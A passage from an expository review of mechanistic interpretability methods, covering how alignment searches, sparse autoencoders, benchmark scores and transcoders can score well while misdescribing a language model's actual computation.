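In the first experiment, they tried to align the absurd gender rule with Pythia-1B, a small language model. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences with singular subjects and tested them on 50 new pairs. The score was the change in the log-odds of the intended verb form. The flexible map had a stronger effect than the rotation in both Pythia-1B and Qwen2-1.5B. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer's score was 2.83 for the flexible map and 2.03 for the rotation, which means the swap multiplied the odds of the intended form by about 17 and 8, respectively. In GPT-2 Medium, both maps multiplied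 the odds by about 12, so rotations may already be working through unrelated directions there.

A factor of 17 does not necessarily change which verb form the model predicts. If the singular is 50 times as likely as the plural before the swap, it is still about 3 times as likely afterward. For comparison, a map trained on real subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B scored 4.3, a factor of about 74.

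No researcher would propose the gender rule, and anyone could refute it by running the model without a swap. The second experiment is more worrying because people might believe its algorithm. The MIB benchmark includes the hypothesis that a model adding two-digit numbers computes a carry variable, which is 1 if the ones digits sum to more than 9. Swapping the carry from "18 and 11", which has none, into "27 and 64" should change the answer from 91 to 81. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of these sums, but Mueller and colleagues could not align it with the carry variable using rotations.

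After training on 34,400 pairs, the flexible map succeeded where rotations had failed. A researcher with only this result might reasonably conclude that rotations had been too restrictive and that the search had found the carry.

### Telling a parasite from a real feature

For the best layer in each task, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points across the plane of the map's two coordinates and recorded how the output changed. In both tasks, the two groups of inputs were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. The inputs' normal positions were all in a region where the output did not change. By contrast, when the map was trained on real subject–verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. One would expect this of a variable the model uses, since its normal values should have their normal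 effects.

They also deleted the two coordinates from Llama's activations, and its accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average. Llama's accuracy evidently depends very little on the two coordinates, if at all, but other components may have compensated for the loss, as GPT-2's backup name movers do.

In the most convincing test, Sutter and colleagues trained maps for incorrect arithmetic. Carrying can only change a sum by 10, but in these maps swapping the carry changes it by some other amount, from 1 to 9. Accuracy was at least 96.6% for every amount, so the score would have supported an algorithm in which carrying the one adds 7. As with Drori's circuit for a nonsense rule, a method that succeeds this easily on false claims provides little evidence for a plausible one. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that Llama may still compute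 a carry, perhaps in a non-linear form that these maps cannot isolate.

Testing on unfamiliar words might not reveal a parasite. In another task, Llama judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", and the map had to make the judgement depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives absent from training, but swaps between the two topics still multiplied the odds of the intended sentiment by 37 on average.

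### The dispute over dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described a similar problem three years earlier. Their toy network copies its input x to the output through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2 × h₂ + h₃

The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, since it would affect the output but never varies. The third carries the signal from input to output. Suppose an experimenter swaps the component along an equal mixture of the first two units from x = 5 into x = 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had swapped h₃.

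Makelov and colleagues then used distributed alignment search to look for the name-position variable in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found contributes little to the names task. Swapping along the direction it found reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average, even with new names and sentence templates. Yet swapping the MLP's entire activation slightly increased the logit difference. The MLP has 3,072 activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later. When they removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They concluded that the swap had created a pathway instead of finding an existing one.

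The results still gave the method some support. Intervening on a direction it found in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, so the model came to prefer the wrong name. Removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the name movers' queries still left a reduction of 127.5%.

Wu and colleagues deny that the MLP direction is an illusion. They call such effects discoveries about distributed representations, and they argue that a faithful representation will often have a part that later layers ignore. The h₃ direction in the toy network has such a part, because adding (0, −1, 2) to the hidden units leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues removed this part, the swap from 5 into 1 gave an output of only 1.8. Makelov and colleagues would therefore reject the direction they consider correct if they applied their own check to it.

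This counterexample depends on swapping along the remaining part of the direction without restoring its length to 1, which gives 1.8. The formula for a swap requires a length of 1, and restoring it brings the output back to 5. The mixture of h₁ and h₂ also gives 5, because the two directions have the same remainder in a network with a single output. The check cannot distinguish them here, so the toy network does not show whether the check works in GPT-2.

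Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about the size of the effect. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. A large percentage reduction in logit difference can reflect a tiny change in probability. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components usually share a task and that three with an effect as large as this one's would reliably change the answer.

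Makelov and colleagues also trained directions on single pairs of facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction matches a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer", and would probably fail on other facts. This criticism is fair for the facts experiment but doesn't apply to the names experiment, where the test used new names and templates.

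Both sides accept that the toy network has more than one valid description. It computes something like x − x + x, which copies x in two ways, and rotating the hidden units would swap the "faithful" and "illusory" directions. Makelov and colleagues argue that this freedom to redescribe the network is artificial in GPT-2, because a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

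Requiring high accuracy would have ruled out the MLP direction, but not the maps for impossible amounts in Llama's carry, which scored above 96%. Parasite features are also a broader category than the dormant pathways of 2023, because the discriminative direction may have a real use elsewhere in the model and the steering direction may vary in normal operation, as the number coordinate does.

A swap along the 45-degree direction does make the verb plural, and someone who only wants to control the verb could use it. One could therefore extend Wu and colleagues' defence to parasites and say that they, too, are facts about the network. But the aligned algorithm implies that the model chooses the verb by the subject's gender, which is false.

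### Maps without a limit on complexity

The restriction to rotations is deliberate and based on the hypothesis that networks store variables as linear directions. Some variables appear to be stored in other ways, so there is reason to allow curved maps too. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved under five assumptions that, if any map is allowed, a perfect one exists between any network and any algorithm for its task.

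The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. No layer may give two different inputs the same activation. This assumption holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. For each possible output, every layer must have some activation that leads to it. This can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must solve the task.

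Under these assumptions, the map can work like an enormous lookup table. Each input produces a different activation, so the two pieces that a swap combines can identify the base and source inputs. The map then only has to translate this combination into an activation that produces the algorithm's answer, regardless of how the network itself solves the task.

Training can find such maps too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues used reversible neural networks, which can bend the activation space but keep the original activation recoverable. With these maps they aligned the name-position algorithm perfectly with untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model learned the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was close to 100% accurate at every stage of the model's training. The solution came from training the map,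 just as it comes from the search when masks find circuits in random networks.

Complex maps can also hide differences between layers that simpler maps reveal. The researchers trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of vectors are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, the variable for "the first pair matches" was much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones. Accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers with non-linear maps, so the apparent location of the variable depended on the choice of map.

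The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and training did not always find one. For an algorithm that stores the first vector, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, probably because the reversible networks were too small. On the names task, the maps also failed when the test sentences had no names in common with the training sentences. Testing on new names can therefore expose this sort of overfitting, though testing on new words did not expose the parasite in the sentiment task.

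Linear maps followed the Pythia model's own ability more closely, reaching high accuracy only late in training, though even they were sometimes more accurate than the model itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find it intuitive to infer from this that the model stores name position linearly, but say they cannot justify the inference formally. They recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear features. In other cases, researchers have to trade accuracy against the complexity of the map without a principled rule.

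### Many perfect explanations of one small network

Even a tiny network can have thousands of explanations with perfect scores. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", then checks that the first is true and the second false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether either is true. When both inputs are 1, the intermediate values are 1 and 1 in the first algorithm and 0 and 0 in the second.

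The network was small enough for the researchers to list every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test inputs with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to assign logic gates to the neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activations, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from algorithms and looked for matches in the network. They tested just two candidates, and both reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, at a total of 159 places in the network.

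As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left the network with less spare capacity.

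It is uncertain how far these counts apply to language models, because nobody can list all of a language model's explanations. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the smallest circuit is not an obvious solution, since they see no good reason to dismiss a quite different explanation just because it has one extra node.

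### Whether non-uniqueness is a Goodhart effect

Méloux and colleagues listed the candidate explanations exhaustively, so no optimizer had steered them towards misleading ones. Thousands of explanations tied on the score, and they would have tied even if nobody had searched for a high value. A tie is therefore not by itself a Goodhart effect. Goodhart's law also requires a goal that the score can diverge from, and there may be no single correct explanation to serve as that goal.

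Some of the ties arise because the same activations can be described in more than one way. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, about 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.3 count as "true", and an AND gate if the threshold is 0.7. Both descriptions fit the activations. A network with spare neurons might also compute the same result in two ways at once, so two algorithms could both be correct.

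For Llama's carry, however, rotations failed, and the search succeeded only once it could stretch and skew two coordinates. With the same freedom, it found equally successful maps for carries that add 3 or 7, so the higher score reflected the flexibility of the map at least as much as anything about addition. This is a Goodhart effect, and it resembles the arithmetic of picking a winner, where a wider search raised the winning score but not the winner's expected quality.

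Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. The comparison is reassuring only for explanations that make the same predictions for every possible experiment. The gender rule and ordinary number agreement both predict the results of the 45-degree swaps, but they predict different continuations of "The woman next to the counter", so running the model on that phrase is enough to choose between them.

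## Sparse autoencoders that reconstruct well without finding the true features

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder without first proposing what algorithm the model uses, then name each latent after the text on which it is active, for example "starts with S". These names help explain the model only if the latents match features that the model uses. But the training objective penalizes only reconstruction error and the sum of the latents' values, so a dictionary of wrong features can have a lower loss than a dictionary of right ones.

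### A latent for S-words that misses "short"

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" as two perpendicular directions, each of length 1. The activation on "short" is the sum of the two, because the word also starts with S. A dictionary with one latent for each direction reconstructs this activation perfectly. Both latents have a value of 1, so L0 is 2 and the values sum to 2.

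If the "short" latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the same activation alone. The sum has length √2, so the latent takes a value of 1.41, and the L0 is 1. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the penalty is smaller. The "starts with S" latent must now be inactive on "short", since otherwise the reconstruction would contain the S direction twice. It still activates on "sand" and "seven" as before.

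Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption. It depends on a hierarchy in which one feature (the word) never occurs without the other (the letter). They trained a dictionary of four latents on four made-up features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. They then let feature 1 occur only with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents were still correct. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss under such a hierarchy.

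Some sparse autoencoders keep only the k largest latents instead of using a sparsity penalty. With this design, absorption frees one of the k places for another latent, which can reduce the reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in these autoencoders too.

Chanin and colleagues take their main example from Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. It does not activate on "short", but latent 1085 activates on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word. To test whether latent 1085 also represents the starting letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns the S direction from labelled examples. Latent 1085's cosine similarity with the S direction (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) is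 only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation on "short" is about five times latent 6510's usual activation, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

The model evidently uses this signal. Ablating latent 1085 affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other latent, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the latent's S component.

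To measure how common this is, they looked for words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the latents for the right letter are silent. They count such a word as absorbed if one latent that contains some of the letter's direction has a much larger ablation effect than any other. Then

absorption rate = absorbed words ÷ words the probe classifies correctly

They chose the thresholds by inspecting the data. The rate is probably an underestimate because it excludes words where several latents share the letter or the main latent is only weakly active. Even so, they found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and no choice of size or sparsity removed it.

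Wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption, even though researchers usually count greater sparsity, and the better reconstruction that a wider dictionary allows, as progress. Researchers usually name a latent by looking at the words on which it is most active, which doesn't reveal the problem. For latent 6510, this produces a list of words that start with S, with "short" missing. A latent that seems to detect deception could have similar gaps.

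### Hedging when there are too few latents

Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity, whereas feature hedging comes from the reconstruction error when a dictionary has fewer latents than the model has features. Suppose a dictionary has only one latent available for features A and B, which are at right angles and absent from most text. Of the 100 inputs where at least one is present, 60 contain A alone and 40 contain both, each with a strength of 1.

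If the latent points along A, it perfectly reconstructs the 60 inputs that contain only A but misses B on the 40 that contain both, so the squared errors add up to 40. If it points two parts along A and one part along B, the squared error is 0.2 on every input, or 20 in total. This halves the error and still uses only one active latent, but the latent no longer matches either feature. On an input that contains only A, it reconstructs 0.8 of A and adds 0.4 of B, which the input doesn't contain.

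*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that dictionaries for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features, so hedging is normal. Strengthening the correlations between features in artificial data raised explained variance but made the latents slightly worse at detecting individual features. A wider dictionary should reduce hedging but may increase absorption.

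A dictionary with exactly the right directions can still activate the wrong latents. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the classical guarantees for L1 penalties require absent features not to resemble the present ones too closely. Dictionaries with far more directions than dimensions violate this condition. For example, suppose features A and B are perpendicular, and an unrelated feature C points halfway between them. When A and B are both present at strength 1, activating C alone at 1.41 gives the same reconstruction as activating the two correct latents, but with a lower penalty (1.41 instead of 2).

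### Dictionaries tested on features that researchers planted

No one knows a language model's true features, but researchers can make artificial activations from features they have chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them. Their sparse autoencoders had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the true sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if its similarity to some latent's direction was above 0.8.

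The experiments covered four sparse autoencoder architectures. TopK keeps the k largest latents on each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and the smaller ones have to reconstruct the activation on their own.

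In the simpler of two settings, all features were equally common. BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained about 67% of the variance, yet each recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. In the more realistic setting, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. Three of the four architectures explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

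So many directions are crowded into 100 dimensions that many different sets of 20 add up to nearly the same activation, and a dictionary can reconstruct it fairly well from the wrong directions. TopK's success in the simpler setting shows that the data there contained enough information to find the features, so the other architectures must have failed for a different reason.

These features occurred independently of each other, unlike those in a real model. SynthSAEBench is more realistic. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the features form hierarchies and correlate with each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on it and found that the Matching Pursuit architecture reconstructed best but was poor at recovering features. Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time, always choosing the one that best fits what is left of the activation. Matryoshka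 recovered features best, despite its poor reconstruction.

They then varied the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the same features overlapped more, and the other architectures explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its latents matched the true features less well. Its more powerful encoder apparently used accidental overlaps between directions, much as the flexible maps for Llama's carry used directions unrelated to carrying.

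Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench, at two levels of sparsity each, and explained variance was less misleading there. They stress that most of the eight dictionaries recovered features poorly despite high explained variance. The worst explained 77% of the variance, but the average similarity between true features and its latents was only 0.31. Still, ranking the dictionaries by explained variance gives almost the same order as ranking them by recovery, with just one neighbouring pair swapped.

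Matryoshka autoencoders came last in recovering the true features at both levels of sparsity here, although they came first for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso on the same benchmark. The two teams measured recovery differently and may have trained with different settings. It is still unclear which architecture finds the true features best, even when those features are known.

### Dictionaries with random parts

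Korznikov and colleagues tested how much worse a dictionary for a real language model becomes when part of it stays random. They trained ordinary dictionaries and three impaired versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The first impaired version has random directions that never change. The second has random directions that training can move, but their similarity to the starting point must stay at 0.8 or above. The third has a random encoder, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the directions, and chance largely determines which inputs activate each latent.

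They compared these versions on three scores besides reconstruction. For interpretability, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which of 100 text passages activate it. Half of the passages do, so guessing would score 0.5. For probing, the experimenter picks the latent that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts. For editing, the experimenter swaps latent values so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

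The impaired dictionaries scored close to the fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
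| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random directions with limited movement | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single impaired version matches the trained dictionary on every score. The 0.69 on probing comes from the version with fixed directions, and the 0.73 on editing comes from the version whose directions had limited movement. Taking the best of three on each score therefore favours the impaired versions. Korznikov and colleagues also report significance tests on three runs of each dictionary. The fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs, the comparisons that found no significant difference are weak evidence that the dictionaries are equally good.

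The version with limited movement is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues chose it because, in one training run, explained variance had already reached 0.80, against a final 0.86, when most directions had barely moved. They calculate that the chance of any random latent being able to reach a similarity of 0.8 to a given feature is practically zero. But a latent can be useful without coming that close. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a limit that allows 0.6 still allows a lot of learning.

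Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.3, lowered explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The two scores meant to reflect meaningful features were therefore less sensitive to the limit than reconstruction was.

One failed run on Llama shows a separate problem with the editing score. A JumpReLU dictionary with fixed random directions explained none of the variance, and its latents did no better than chance on probing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained dictionary. The score averages whether the edit changes the intended fact and whether it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, all the dictionaries scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Similar editing scores at those layers are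 therefore little evidence that the dictionaries are equally good.

### Whether the metrics or the dictionaries are at fault

If a score barely falls when part of a dictionary is random, a high score is not good evidence for the dictionary, though it is not evidence against it either. Korznikov and colleagues accept this in the latest version of their paper, calling their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

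*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) comes closest to a direct response. It tests two other kinds of damage on a Gemma Scope dictionary. One version shuffles the directions, so each latent is active on the same inputs as before but writes another latent's direction. The other version is entirely random, with a threshold set to match the original's L0. The table includes two more SAEBench scores, SCR and TPP, which also involve removing latents.

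| Score | Original | Shuffled directions | Random throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, original version | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, sae-probes version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling ruins the dictionary as a description of the activations, but the probing and interpretability scores stay the same because they depend only on when each latent is active. This explains much of what Korznikov and colleagues found. Their dictionaries had random directions but freely trained encoders, so they should do fairly well on both scores.

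The fully random dictionary did worse on all six scores, so training does achieve something measurable. But Chanin warns that its probing accuracy of 0.744 is high enough that someone might mistake the dictionary for a weak but meaningful one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary's size alone can inflate this score. With tens of thousands of latents, a few will match any given concept by chance, and the test uses the best one.

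This defence works for the experiments on language models but not for those on artificial data, where the true features were known and three of four architectures missed more than 90% of them. That is evidence against the dictionaries themselves, although real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than random directions in 100 dimensions. TopK did much better on the artificial data, but Korznikov and colleagues dismiss this as an artifact of the simple setting, because impaired TopK dictionaries also scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on Gemma-2-2B. Their argument assumes that the scores would have been higher if TopK had found better features, and their own results give reason to doubt that.

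They recommend training the three impaired versions alongside any new architecture and reporting how far it outscores them. This would at least remove the part of a score that an impaired dictionary can also get.

### An audit of SAEBench

The damaged dictionaries were a small part of Chanin's paper, which audits six of the scores in SAEBench, a suite Chanin helped write. TPP (targeted probe perturbation) tests whether removing the latents most closely tied to one category, such as a profession, harms a classifier for that category more than classifiers for similar ones. SCR (spurious correlation removal) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two attributes, such as profession and gender when all the doctors in its training data were men. It measures how much of the confusion disappears when the experimenter removes the latents tied to gender.

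Chanin first scored the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. The spread of those scores determines how far apart two dictionaries' scores must be before a single run of each can distinguish them.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing, sae-probes version, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
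| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Probing, original version, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, removing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. The 0.03 gap that Korznikov and colleagues found on probing is also below the smallest reliable difference for that score, though they averaged over three runs, which makes smaller differences reliable.

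Chanin next tracked the scores of four dictionaries during training on 1.5 billion tokens. SCR and TPP fell as training went on when the test removed 500 latents. At its usual setting of 10 latents, SCR still fell for two of the four. One would expect a dictionary to improve as it trains, so Chanin takes this as proof that the scores are faulty. Another possibility, given what the training objective rewards, is that training makes dictionaries worse in some way that these scores reflect.

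Artificial data can help decide between the two. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on SynthSAEBench and used rank correlation to compare their scores with how closely their latents matched the true features. The correlation is 1 if the score ranks the dictionaries correctly, 0 if the two rankings are unrelated and −1 if the ranking is reversed.

The SCR metric is clearly at fault. At its usual setting, it had a correlation of 0.65 but ranked a dictionary of the exact true features below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. With 500 latents removed, its correlation was −0.64. TPP is harder to judge. Its correlation was −0.03 at the usual setting but 0.60 with 500 latents removed, the setting at which TPP had fallen during training. The correlation was even higher (0.71) on features too rare for the dictionaries to represent at all, so TPP may be measuring something other than the quality of the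 latents.

Probing did best, with a correlation between 0.48 and 0.87 on features that the dictionaries had room for, depending on the task and the number of latents. It stops being informative near the top of its range. With 16 latents, almost every dictionary identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check interpretability or editing in this way because those tests need real text.

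Chanin considers the sae-probes version of probing the most reliable score overall. It uses 113 sets of texts instead of 5 and tunes the classifier more carefully. Yet the dictionary with shuffled directions scored exactly the same as the original, 0.881, so even this score does not measure half of what a dictionary contains.

### When researchers choose architectures by a benchmark

None of these scores is part of the training loss, but the audit shows that a score outside the loss can still be a poor check. It can be noisy, be unaffected by the directions, or rank a perfect dictionary below flawed ones.

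Researchers add to the problem by using the scores to choose architectures. A paper proposes a small change to an architecture and shows that some of the scores improve, and later papers build on the change. This process selects for dictionaries that score well on SAEBench, even though no gradient passes through the benchmark, so SAEBench is no longer an outside check on the chosen architectures.

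When the variants are similar, such a search mostly picks winners by chance. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka three times each. Of 34 scores and settings, the variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven, four of which measured reconstruction. On nine of the 34, each of the three training runs gave a different winner. A researcher who ran the comparison only once would have found a winner on all 34 without seeing that it could change between runs.

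A search can also find changes that raise one score at the expense of another. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared training on randomly chosen activations with training on activations chosen to be far apart. The second method gave higher interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons, so someone optimizing for interpretability would adopt it despite its lower reconstruction scores. It concentrates training on unusually large activations, which may make the latents easier to describe without making them a better account of what the model does on ordinary text.

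### Similar scores, different features

Two dictionaries trained on the same model should contain largely the same latents if they find the model's true features. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by training dictionaries on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and comparing them with one trained on 500 million. Many of the scores hardly depended on the amount of data. In one configuration, the dictionary recovered 99.3% of the loss with 5 million tokens and 99.5% with 500 million.

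To compare the latents themselves, they paired each latent in the smaller-data dictionary with one in the 500-million-token dictionary, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They called a latent shared if both pairings matched it to the same partner with a similarity above 0.7. The table shows the results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | Both methods choose the same partner | Shared latents |
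|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Latents paired across runs can still have different meanings. In one weakly similar pair, the latent from the smaller run responds to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner responds to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

The middle column may also make the dictionaries look better than they are. Ghosh and colleagues give three example pairs, and in two of them the latents have the same position in both dictionaries, such as number 2782 in each. With many thousands of positions, this would be very unlikely unless both dictionaries started from the same random weights. If they did, some of the agreement probably comes from the shared start, and dictionaries with different starting weights would agree less.

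Other researchers have varied the starting weights directly. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which dictionaries that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a more extreme result for training with limited computing power. Reconstruction seemed to have converged, but the similarity between dictionaries was within 1.5% of the similarity between random ones.

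Ghosh and colleagues report that later work found that the latents that change from run to run contribute little to reconstruction and lie in groups of dimensions that do recur. A more charitable interpretation, then, is that the dictionaries capture the same important regions of activation space but divide them along different axes. That would be good enough for someone who only needs the reconstruction, but it would not justify treating a particular latent as a unit of the model's computation, as researchers do when they name it or build a circuit from it.

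Better agreement between runs would not prove that the latents are right, either. In the experiment with four made-up features, absorption lowers the loss, so repeated runs should tend to learn the same "starts with S" latent with the same gap at "short".

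## Transcoders that reproduce a model's outputs by a different computation

A transcoder predicts the output of a layer's MLP from the MLP's input. Researchers then replace the MLP with the transcoder and treat its latents as the steps of the layer's computation. A transcoder can therefore produce the right output through different steps from the MLP's, an error that a sparse autoencoder cannot make.

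Researchers accepted this risk because transcoders make circuits much easier to trace. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), one of the papers that introduced them, wanted to follow features through MLPs in a way that doesn't depend on the input. With autoencoders, the path from a latent before an MLP to a latent after it runs through thousands of neurons, each with a nonlinear response. A transcoder replaces those neurons with

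value of latent i = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

predicted output = Σ (value of latent i) × dᵢ

where x is the MLP's input, eᵢ is the direction that latent i reads, dᵢ is the direction it writes, and bᵢ is a constant. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If latent i has a value of 2 and its output direction has a dot product of 0.3 with the direction that a later latent reads, it directly contributes 0.6 to that latent. Olah admits to having underappreciated how radical the move from modelling representation to modelling computation was.

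### A data point that only the transcoder memorized

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can go wrong even on a single layer. The note calls itself "very preliminary" and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. In the model, the layer outputs the absolute value of each input coordinate:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the right solution, with one latent for each coordinate's positive values and one for its negative values.

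Olah then made a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), recur throughout the training data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra latent, which adds

p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

to the output. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, this latent has a value of 3 − 2 = 1 on p, so it writes the correct output (1, 1, 1) by itself. The ordinary solution would need three active latents. On other inputs the extra latent is nearly always silent, because the first three coordinates rarely add up to more than 2. The layer treats p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorized something that the layer did not.

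The three ordinary latents now have to be inactive on p, since otherwise the output there would be too large. Olah found that they had rotated to achieve this. Suppose the latent for x₁ now reads x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃, and the other two change in the same way. On (0.8, 0, 0), the transcoder still correctly outputs 0.8. On (0.8, 0.6, 0), it outputs 0.5 and 0.2, but the layer outputs 0.8 and 0.6. If most coordinates are usually zero, such inputs are rare and the error hardly affects the reconstruction score.

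The transcoder memorizes an input this way only if its training data repeats the input and its objective rewards sparsity. Without the sparsity reward, using one latent instead of three does not lower the loss. To measure memorization, Olah took what each latent adds to the output on p and subtracted its largest coordinate from its component along p, counting negative results as zero. The extra latent adds (1, 1, 1) and scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. An ordinary latent adds (1, 0, 0) and scores zero, because 0.58 − 1 is negative. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, the product of the two determined how much the transcoder memorized.

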